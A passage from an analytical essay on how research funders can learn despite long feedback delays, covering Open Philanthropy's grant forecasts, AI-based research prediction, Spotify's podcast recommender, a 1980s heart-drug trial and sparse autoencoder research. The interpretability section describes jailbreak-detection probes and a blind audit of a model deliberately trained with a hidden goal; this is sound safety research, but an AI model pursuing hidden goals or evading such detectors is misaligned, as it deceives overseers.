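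These are sensible things to check, since a group that can't hire probably won't do much research, but they are weak evidence of whether the research is good. If, for example, 75% of good lines of research and 65% of bad ones lead to three published papers within two years, the papers have a likelihood ratio of 1.15, below the minimum of 1.33 that the funder in the worked example needed to change its decision. A forecaster could predict the papers perfectly, with a perfect score of 0, and the funder would still know almost nothing about whether to pay for a larger programme.

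Two other examples have a different weakness. One gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. This predicts the funder's own behaviour, and it will usually come true if the funder renews most grants by default. The other gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would call the work "very good" after two years. If that comes true, it shows that the grant investigator understands the expert's taste. It is evidence about the research only to the extent that the expert is right, and the reviews of MIRI's work showed that this can be hard to establish.

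A grant meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI aims to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can score by a deadline whether it did, so the staff had to predict nearer-term outcomes. Prieto described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and reported that not everyone at Open Philanthropy found the predictions valuable, partly because they had little connection to decisions. He also pointed out that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance, while the Brier score counts every question equally. For example, an investigator can score very well on ten questions about hiring but be wrong about the one question that should have decided the grant.

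Prieto suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad strategic questions. A smaller change would be for the funder to write beside each prediction what it would do differently if the prediction proved wrong. If it would do nothing differently, the prediction may still be useful for holding a grantee to its plans, but it won't help the funder decide where to give next.

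### Why distant predictions looked no harder

About half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon, though one would expect longer-range predictions to be less accurate.

He suspected that the staff's choice of questions explained this. They can ask about almost anything when predicting a year ahead, but for five years ahead they may stick to the few things that still seem predictable. Evidence from elsewhere fits this explanation. Accuracy fell for more distant outcomes at the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, a site where users choose their own. Calendar time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for research, since predicting what a study will find is equally hard whether the study finishes on time or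 two years late.

The distant predictions with known results were also an unusual group. A four-year prediction could be due by March 2022 only if staff had written it by March 2018, so this comparison provides little evidence about the predictions they have made since. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy could predict ten years ahead as accurately as one.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence on Open Philanthropy's behalf by searching for past collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that they were hard to learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters had stated probabilities. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts. The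 collections also usually lacked a baseline from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to show how hard the questions had been.

Open Philanthropy's forecasts avoid the second problem and some of the first, but they also lack a good baseline. Always forecasting 50% is easy to beat. A better baseline would be to always forecast the percentage of earlier grantees that met the same kind of target. If staff could not beat that, their knowledge of the particular grant would not be improving their forecasts.

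### Self-scoring, missing scores and later data

The person who wrote each prediction usually also scored it, because they were the one in contact with the grantee. Prieto warned that staff might unintentionally choose easy questions or interpret ambiguous results in their own favour. Outsiders could score the predictions instead, but they would need confidential information and a lot of background, and their requests might annoy grantees.

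The 743 scored predictions are not a random sample, because staff often put off scoring predictions about active grants until they wrote up a renewal. Staff marked another 115 as "not assessed", including some with criteria too vague or subjective to apply and some that would have taken too long to check. Predictions about whether research had been useful seem especially likely to be in this group. If so, the published score mostly reflects the questions that were easy to settle. Prieto also called his whole analysis exploratory, because he formed his hypotheses after seeing the data.

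Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says its grantmakers still often make such predictions. Its forecasting page gives no newer scores. The page is a record of its fund for outside forecasting projects, and the fund closed in March 2026.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants mostly in global health, has published more recent figures. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had a result. Their calibration was reasonable, but forecasts above 50% tended to be slightly too high and those below 50% slightly too low. GiveWell thought its bigger problem was timing. In January 2022, for example, it made a grant for dispensers that treat drinking water, and gave a 60% chance that its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. It did not have enough new data to update the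 estimate by then, even though water treatment has far better feedback than AI alignment.

### Forming a view before making the grant

Predicting the value of research requires some idea of what success would look like. Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research in late 2023, thought the funder had often lacked one. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that most of these grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 seemed to be based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She called this "totally reasonable", but wanted an account of which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what success would mean.

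Cotra had taken the other approach herself. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, and she made about 50 emergency grants in six weeks. The research bets seemed reasonable to her, but nobody had worked out how, for example, a given kind of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) would lead to a technique that helped prevent an AI takeover.

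Cotra gave a fair account of the case for relying on advisers instead. Forming a view on every research direction takes a lot of work, and little money goes out in the meantime. At the end, the funder will probably still find that reasonable people disagree and will want to diversify its grants, which it could have done from the start.

She answered that doing the homework changes the details of the grants. A funder with its own view can help researchers find the version of their idea that best serves the funder's goals. It can also respond to bad news. If somebody said that interpretability hadn't had much success in four years, she wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things.

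Her second point matters most for learning. If a funder backs someone for being a good researcher, a disappointing result can at most lower its opinion of that researcher, and perhaps not by much, since good researchers often fail. The funder can't use the result to decide whether to leave the field, because it never said what the field should have achieved by then. A funder that defers to advisers can also learn which of them to trust, but only if it records what each one expected. By the time Cotra considered the job, everyone who had worked on these grants had left, and anything they had learned but not written down was presumably lost.

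The choice is less clear for direct value. Cotra compromised by handling renewals as usual and putting her effort into one programme, which paid for tests of how well AI systems can carry out tasks on their own. The call for proposals, which was unusually narrow and explained in detail which tests would be informative, led to $25 million in grants. Cotra was fairly happy with the result, but acknowledged that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with less effort. Her grants would have had to do twice as much good per dollar to justify the time only if the unspent money were worthless. A funder can spend that money later, so the requirement is lower, though it may still be high when the problem is urgent. She did not consider her attempt to run the whole programme this way "a wild success". The tests were also a favourable case, because people can see fairly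 soon whether a test is too easy. A funder would find it harder to say in advance what five years of theoretical work should produce.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI models that could predict which research will work might give funders some of their feedback before a project starts. In a first test, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asked models to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The standard models of the time did no better than chance. The researchers then trained a model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it the ability to search the literature. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for groups of five specialists deciding by majority vote. That is a difference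 of only seven pairs, and the specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair. The system was also right on 63.6% of unpublished ideas, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results.

Choosing what to try next is closer to a funder's job. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI model wrote everyone's code so that programming skill did not affect the comparison. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost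 $9,123.

This is a large advantage in a setting with very good feedback. Scoring an attempt usually took under ten minutes, the scores had little noise, and the researchers had already chosen the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the tasks without telling them how the results would be scored. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so it is unclear how much their efficiency would have fallen.

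*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of late evidence. The researchers took records of AI agents working on engineering and research tasks, stopped each at a point where two directions were open, and had 14 models choose between them. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models averaged 62.3% when the record up to that point already contained the decisive fact, and 21.0% when the evidence appeared only in substantial later work. Longer reasoning did not help the two models tested for this. The delays lasted for part of a single task, while a funder may wait years.

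A pilot experiment can supply some of the missing evidence. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built models that choose which of many candidate experiments a research agent should run in full, a small-scale version of a funder's problem. Choosing from the plans, code and earlier results raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Running small pilots before choosing raised it to 0.729.

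When no experiment can settle the matter, researchers have had to train or test models on the same substitutes that human funders use. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations, which the paper treats as feedback from the scientific community. Early citation counts undervalue novel work, and such a model may learn to do the same. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with experienced AI safety researchers on 92 pairs of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the model shared the researchers' opinions, including any mistaken ones.

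AI can therefore shorten the time researchers spend choosing and running experiments, at least where they can score the results quickly. It does much less to shorten the wait to find out whether a result matters. Suppose the five-year delay in the worked example consisted of two years of experiments and three years before anyone used the results. Making the experiments 2.3 times as fast would cut the delay to about 3.9 years and raise the value of the 70/30 signal from $0.8 million to $0.96 million, still slightly less than the probe costs. If the experiments took no time, the signal's value would rise to $1.1 million.

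Faster research may also make decisions lapse sooner. If the annual chance of lapsing rose from 15% to 25% as the field sped up, the signal that took 3.9 years would be worth $0.6 million, less than before the experiments became faster. In AI alignment, the systems that some of the research is for may also arrive sooner, which would bring the decisive evidence forward but leave funders less time to act on it.

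## When early signals can stand in for late results: a recommender system and a heart-drug trial

The audio streaming service Spotify found a way to judge new podcasts weeks before it could see whether listeners stayed with them. Cardiologists in the 1980s also relied on an early measurement that seemed just as sensible, but the drugs they chose with it raised their patients' risk of death. Spotify and the cardiologists both had enough final outcomes to check whether their early signals had worked, but funders of exploratory research rarely do.

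### Repeated choices with late results

Statisticians call a repeated choice among options of unknown value a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing ten machines learns about a machine only by playing it, so each play gives information and may also earn money. Regret is how much more the gambler would have earned by always playing the best machine.

Delay makes regret worse because the gambler has to keep choosing while waiting. If each payout arrives 100 plays late, the gambler makes 100 choices before learning anything. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* that the number of choices made during the wait matters more than its length in days. A popular online service, for example, may make millions of predictions about a new item in a week.

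Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, so it counted how many days a listener played a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Its earlier system learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days before, so it gave every newer show the same standard estimate, regardless of how the show's first listeners had behaved.

### How Spotify used incomplete results

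*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses each day's listening as it comes in. For every show, the system estimates what share of listeners will return on each of the 60 days, and how uncertain each estimate is. It learns how the days are related from 200 older podcasts with complete 60-day records. If shows that did well on day 10 usually did well on day 40, a good tenth day raises a new show's estimate for day 40 and makes it less uncertain. As the real figures for day 40 arrive, they gradually replace the estimate. The system therefore relies on early data only to the extent that they predicted later listening in past shows, and relies on them less as later data come in.

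The basic algorithm uses its current estimates to draw one plausible value for each show, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with little data will sometimes get a high draw, so the system keeps trying new shows without recommending them all equally.

The researchers defined the "value of progressive feedback" as the amount by which incomplete records reduce uncertainty about a show's long-term appeal, beyond what the complete records reveal. It measures information in Shannon's sense, not the gain from a better decision. If V is the value of progressive feedback, the upper bound on regret in each round is e^(−V) times what it would be without the early data. In the simplest version of their model, if early data cut the remaining variance to a quarter, V is 0.69 and the bound halves. If early data are pure noise, V is zero and the system loses nothing by waiting for the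 complete records. V doesn't depend on how the system picks shows, so a company can estimate it from old records before changing the system.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulations with real listening records from 200 shows. Waiting 60 days for complete results led to heavy losses at the start. A simple proxy, whether the listener came back the day after discovering the show, did about as badly for the first 60 days and then did worse than waiting, because it kept favouring the wrong shows. The combined method did almost as well as an imaginary system that received all 60 days of results immediately. But when the researchers replaced what they had learned from past shows with an uninformative starting belief, the method did no better than waiting. Both versions used the same early data, so the advantage came from having learned from past shows how early data related to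 later results.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users, randomly assigning each to the old or the new way of ranking a row of podcast suggestions. Both versions showed recently released podcasts about equally often. Each time the new version showed one, users were nearly 30% more likely to start listening, and they listened more than 50% longer over the next 60 days. Six months later, the researchers used the long-term results to confirm that the new version had shifted recommendations from shows people soon dropped to shows they kept playing.

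Across all podcasts, listening days per suggestion rose by 7%, while slightly fewer suggestions led anyone to start a show. On that short-term measure alone, the new system would have looked a little worse.

The version in the live test also did no deliberate exploration. It always ranked shows by its best current estimate, so the whole gain came from interpreting existing data better. A research funder might likewise learn more by working out what the early results of its past grants meant than by making more speculative grants.

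### When an early observation helps

To explain why a proxy can save time, Mann and colleagues describe a shop that wants to recommend e-books that buyers will finish within 90 days. After one day, the shop can see how far a buyer has read. It can then split its prediction into two questions: how far people get in this book on the first day, and how often people who get that far finish. It can answer the first quickly and the second with data from older books. This works only if the link between first-day reading and finishing is much the same from book to book. In a simulation where the proxy was pure noise, using it usually did worse than ignoring it.

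Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much such observations can help in the worst case. In their model, choosing an option immediately produces a visible state, such as "the buyer read a third of the book". The final loss, a number between 0 and 1, arrives d rounds later and depends on the state alone, whichever option led to it. With K options and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret without the early states grows as

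√((K + d) × T)

If each state predicts the final loss in a stable way, the smaller of the delay d and the number of states replaces d in the bound on regret. With K = 10 options, a delay of 100 rounds and three states, the sum K + d = 110 becomes 10 + 3 = 13. The bound depends on the square root of this sum, so it falls by a factor of about 2.9. With 100 or more states there would be no improvement, because learning what each state means would take as long as waiting for the results.

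That is the long-run rate, and the benefit takes time to appear. The researchers' algorithm uses a state only after receiving about d final losses from it, or 100 for each of the three states in the example. They also proved a lower limit on regret for any method, which implies that, in the hardest cases, early states can't improve the rate until the number of rounds exceeds roughly the number of states times the delay, here about 300.

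If the link between states and losses can shift arbitrarily, the early states do not improve the rate. A state that predicted success last month may now predict failure, and the chooser finds out only d rounds later. This too is a worst-case result, so early states could still help when the link drifts slowly.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Those with frequent extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were about four times as likely to die. The link was plausible because, according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very effectively. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took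 them, as Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), although no trial had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial to find out, which DeMets and Friedman describe in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A pilot study had confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats and had found no major toxicity. In the main trial, which began in 1987, patients who had survived a heart attack first tried one or more of the drugs. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue, so every patient who went on to the treatment group had already passed the proxy test. The researchers then randomly gave each remaining patient either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

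The researchers were confident enough that they planned to test only for a benefit. An independent monitoring board added a warning threshold for harm before the trial started. When the board first looked at the results, in September 1988, it saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, without knowing which group had received the drugs. It decided that these were too few deaths to act on. Some reports were late, and the complete figures for that date were 10 and 22. By April 1989 the difference had grown, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only about 15% of the expected deaths had occurred.

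| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

These final figures include seven people on the drugs and one on placebo whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest. The average follow-up was only ten months, according to Journal Watch (1991).

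Moricizine stayed in the trial because its early results looked slightly favourable. The researchers also began giving some patients a placebo in the first two weeks, when everyone had previously taken a drug. In those two weeks, 17 people died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The original design could not have revealed this danger because it had no comparison group for those weeks.

### Why the proxy failed

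If the extra beats had caused all the additional deaths, suppressing them could have cut mortality by up to three-quarters. But they may have been partly a symptom of a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would leave most of the danger. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but they more than doubled the death rate, so they must also have done harm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients on the drugs had arrhythmias about as often as those on placebo but were more likely to die from them. Fleming and DeMets thought unintended effects of this kind were the most important general reason such proxies fail, though they called their explanations of particular cases speculative.

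In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that takes the place of the outcome patients care about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test, under which a surrogate must predict the real outcome and also capture the treatment's full effect on it. Once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate has changed over time, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the doctor's prediction of whether the patient will die. Fleming and DeMets put the distinction between predicting an outcome and standing in for it as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The number of extra beats met the first condition but failed the second.

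Prentice stressed that whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. How much people smoke may be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons. It would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to protect smokers, because a pill that worked would prevent cancer without changing how much anyone smoked.

How well a drop in cholesterol predicts a drop in deaths depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total mortality rose by 1%, so lower cholesterol was nearly worthless as evidence that these treatments, as a group, saved lives. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality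 by 30%.

Few surrogates pass Prentice's test, and the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A funder can often accept a lower standard. Fleming and DeMets rejected surrogates as the main measure in nearly all final trials, but considered them useful in earlier trials for deciding whether a treatment is promising enough to justify a large one. A funder faces a similar decision after an exploratory grant. In *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium*, the cardiologist Udelson suggests treating a change in a biological marker as a "probability signal" and measuring its strength across past trials. For a funder, this means estimating the milestone's likelihood ratio.

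On this view, suppressing extra beats was a reasonable ground for running the trial. The mistake was to treat hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of that proxy, when a randomised trial could show the effect on deaths within two years.

Doctors may also have learned too broad a lesson from the failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the warning against flecainide from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Whether a proxy succeeds or fails in a test, the result is evidence mainly about similar cases.

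### What a funder would need to trust a milestone

A funder with a few dozen grants and no final outcomes can't estimate how well any milestone predicts those outcomes. The funder may have a persuasive account of why the milestone matters, but that account could be wrong, as the cardiologists' was.

Even after outcomes begin to arrive, the funder will for some time have too few to judge the milestone. Suppose it learns how 30 grants turned out. Four of the six good grants had reached the milestone, as had seven of the 24 bad ones. The estimated likelihood ratio is 2.3, but the 95% interval runs from about 1, which would make the milestone worthless, to 5.3, which would make it excellent. The funder would need final outcomes for roughly 130 grants to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a 70/30 milestone has a likelihood ratio above the 1.33 needed in the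 earlier worked example. Spotify, by comparison, had 200 past shows, typically with thousands of listeners each.

The theory of delayed bandits leads to a similar conclusion. A funder that makes ten grants a year and waits five years for results makes 50 decisions before the first outcome arrives. If it sorts early results into three grades, then in the worst case it may need about 150 grants, or 15 years, before the grades improve its decisions. A funder that starts with sound knowledge of the field could do much better, because the theory assumes no such knowledge. The calculation is also a reason to use a few broad grades, such as "used by nobody", "used only by the grantee" and "used by an independent team". A detailed scorecard may describe each project more fully, but the funder will have too few similar cases to learn what each score means.

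A funder may be able to find some of the missing cases in other people's records. It could collect research programmes that began 15 or 20 years ago, note what was visible after two years, and compare that with what people eventually used. The collection would have to include forgotten programmes, since famous successes alone can't show how often failures reached the same milestone. The notes on each programme's first two years would have to include only what people could have seen at the time. This would take months, but several funders could share the work and the results.

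Past cases help only if the link between early signals and late results still holds. In AI, a technique that looks promising on today's systems may not work on systems built differently, so a milestone that predicted usefulness ten years ago may not do so now. The link can also weaken because the funder relies on it. Once money depends on a score, researchers have a reason to raise it, even in ways that don't make the work more useful. This is a particular risk where researchers design their own measures, as they often do in interpretability. Doctors had preferred encainide and flecainide partly because these drugs suppressed extra heartbeats better than the alternatives, but that turned out not to predict their safety.

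A grant can also affect the final outcome in ways its milestones don't measure. An alignment project might reach every milestone and still do harm if its published methods help other people build dangerous systems sooner, as MIRI feared. A project that misses all its milestones might still do good by training someone who later solves a different problem. The funder has to look for such effects separately, as the trial did by counting every death and not only those from arrhythmia.

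To test a milestone on its own grants, a funder also needs to know what happened to the projects that missed it. Spotify could learn about podcasts it seldom recommended by observing people who found them through search. A funder that ends every project after a missed milestone usually won't find out what those projects would have achieved. It could follow the ones that found funding elsewhere, but these are probably better than the average project that missed the milestone. A fairer test would be to continue a few of the projects, chosen at random. The funder would give up some direct value by doing this, and with so few projects it could detect a bad milestone only if the milestone predicted results very badly.

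## Progress on a measure without clear progress on the goal: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools for interpreting what happens inside an AI model. Researchers could score each new version as soon as they had trained it, and the scores kept improving. But in 2025, a team at Google DeepMind found that a much simpler method did better than SAEs on a practical task. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

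### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Some of these numbers are the outputs of simple units called neurons. Early studies suggested that researchers could not tell what a model was representing by checking which neurons were active, because a single neuron could respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron belongs to many patterns.

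An SAE is a second neural network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It describes the activations x of one token as a combination of "features", usually many more features than there are numbers in x. The strength of feature i is

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The SAE then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern d_i for each active feature:

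x̂ = c + Σ f_i × d_i

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, weighted by λ. (Many versions penalise the total strength of the features instead, which is easier to optimise.) Without the penalty, an SAE could copy the activations, which would explain nothing. The penalty forces it to describe each token with perhaps a few dozen features out of 100,000. Researchers hoped that these features would match concepts that people recognise, but neither term of the loss depends on whether anyone can understand a feature or do anything with it.

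In 2023 Anthropic researchers reported that the features of a small language model were much easier to understand than its neurons. If SAEs worked as well on large models, people might be able to read off any part of a model's internal state, including signs that it was deceiving its users.

AI companies did much of the early work with their own staff. At one stage, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make SAEs work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. Grants and training programmes supported researchers elsewhere. For instance, MATS, which Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, placed newcomers on SAE projects with experienced mentors. Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, says this kind of interpretability research grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

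### Scores that kept improving

Researchers judged SAEs mainly by their reconstruction error and their sparsity, the average number of features active on a token. They often measured the error by putting the reconstruction back into the model and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. An SAE can always get a lower error by using more features, so researchers counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error at the same sparsity.

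In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) look back on this period with some regret. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat lower error showed about what an SAE could do.

Training minimises the error directly, and hundreds of people were looking for designs that lowered it further, so the error was likely to fall whether or not SAEs would be useful. Suppose the chance of a clear improvement within a year was 95% if SAEs were going to be useful and 90% if they weren't. The improvement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and a funder who had given SAEs a 20% chance of being useful would raise that estimate to 21%.

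Another common measure, the interpretability score, came closer to what people wanted. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to estimate how active the feature is in other passages. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the feature's actual activity, and researchers usually averaged it over all of an SAE's features.

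Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how misleading the average interpretability score can be. The sparsity penalty depends only on how many features are active on average, not on how evenly the activity is spread. In an SAE with 1,000 features, of which 50 are active on a typical token, each feature could be active on 5% of tokens. Or 40 features could be active on every token and the other 960 on about 1% each. The penalty is the same in both cases. If the 40 constant features are uninterpretable and the other 960 are perfectly clear, the average score is 0.96. But four-fifths of the features active on a typical token are uninterpretable, and weighting the scores by how often each feature is active gives 0.20. Real SAEs did develop features that were active very often and hard to interpret. The team largely eliminated them by changing the penalty, which slightly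 increased reconstruction error.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Training pushed down the average number of active features, and some SAEs achieved a low average in a way that made them harder to interpret. Reconstruction error may have a different problem, because it may have been a poor measure of usefulness from the start. A funder could deal with the first problem by changing a good measure from time to time, but it would need to replace a measure that was never informative.

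*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt by pointing out that SAEs, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are random. Such a network has learned nothing. If its features look as sensible as those of a trained network, sensible-looking features are not evidence about what training has taught a model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance.

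The features an SAE finds in a random network may still be real features of the text. A random network passes on some information about which words it received, so an SAE may correctly find a feature for a certain word. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs showed far more structure than chance would produce. But running the same analysis on an untrained network is an easy control, and a funder in 2023 could have used it to see how much of an interpretability score to ignore.

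### Comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues wanted to test SAEs without reference to interpretability, reasoning that a tool that would one day do ambitious things should already do something useful. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless prompts and fit one weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts. A probe is quick to train but hard to interpret. The team expected a detector built from a few clear SAE features to handle new jailbreaks better than a probe, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

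The team used about 4,000 prompts for training, 1,000 similar ones for checking, and 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks, for the main test. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. (NIH's percentile scores got about 0.54 on the same statistic.) The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data. A detector combining about 20 features was good enough on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap for single features.

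The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored less than 0.003 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but about 0.04 to 0.05 below it on the new ones. The part of the activations that the SAEs discarded as error evidently contained information that mattered for this task.

Even when the SAEs clearly did worse, it was hard to tell why. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done worse. Or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true. The first would count against the whole approach, while the others might only mean that the SAEs need improvement.

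*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published the same year, tested probes on a much wider range of datasets, concentrating on difficult conditions in which SAEs seemed most likely to help. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the project, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result more convincing and also suggests that a less persistent team could easily have published a positive one.

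SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests covering more than 200 SAEs, showed that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably bring better results in practice. The Matryoshka SAE was considerably better at separating concepts, but it scored slightly worse on the usual measures, so a laboratory that used them to choose between designs would have rejected it.

A single defeat is weak evidence against SAEs, as Smith and colleagues stressed, because nobody knew in advance which tasks suited them. Suppose a powerful method would beat strong alternatives on half the tasks that researchers thought promising, and a weak one on a tenth of them. One defeat then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and lowers the probability that the method is powerful from 50% to 36%. Four independent defeats would lower it to 9%. By early 2025 there had been at least four: two on probing, one on making models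 forget dangerous knowledge and one on steering their behaviour. These used similar SAEs, so they weren't fully independent, and the probability should be somewhat higher than 9%. The team called its own result disheartening but said it wouldn't have justified a change of direction without the others. In light of all the results, the team stopped most of its basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field was "over-invested" in them.

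### Finding what nobody was looking for

Nearly all the tests that SAEs lost began with a known target. When the target is known, such as harmful requests, researchers can collect examples and train a probe to detect it. They can't do this when they don't know what is wrong with a model, but they can still use an SAE, because it learns its features from unlabelled text.

SAEs did help in this way during the harmful-request experiment. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in the data were in the harmless set, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data before training the linear probe, so some of the probe's success was due to the SAEs. However, other researchers had found similar flaws by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

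Blind audits test discovery more directly. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, and four teams who did not know the goal tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs. This is strong evidence that SAEs can help people find something they were not told about, because the teams' answers could be checked against the known goal. It doesn't show that the SAEs were necessary. Searching the training data by meaning was also effective, though it requires access to that data.

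Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that people who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset. For instance, they credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. More than a year after Google DeepMind's results, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

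The division between known and unknown targets is plausible, but people settled on it after seeing the results. The Google DeepMind team originally expected SAEs to do well on a known target. A funder should therefore ask for new blind audits before relying on this division, preferably with some teams using SAEs and equally skilled teams using any other methods.

### The return to neurons

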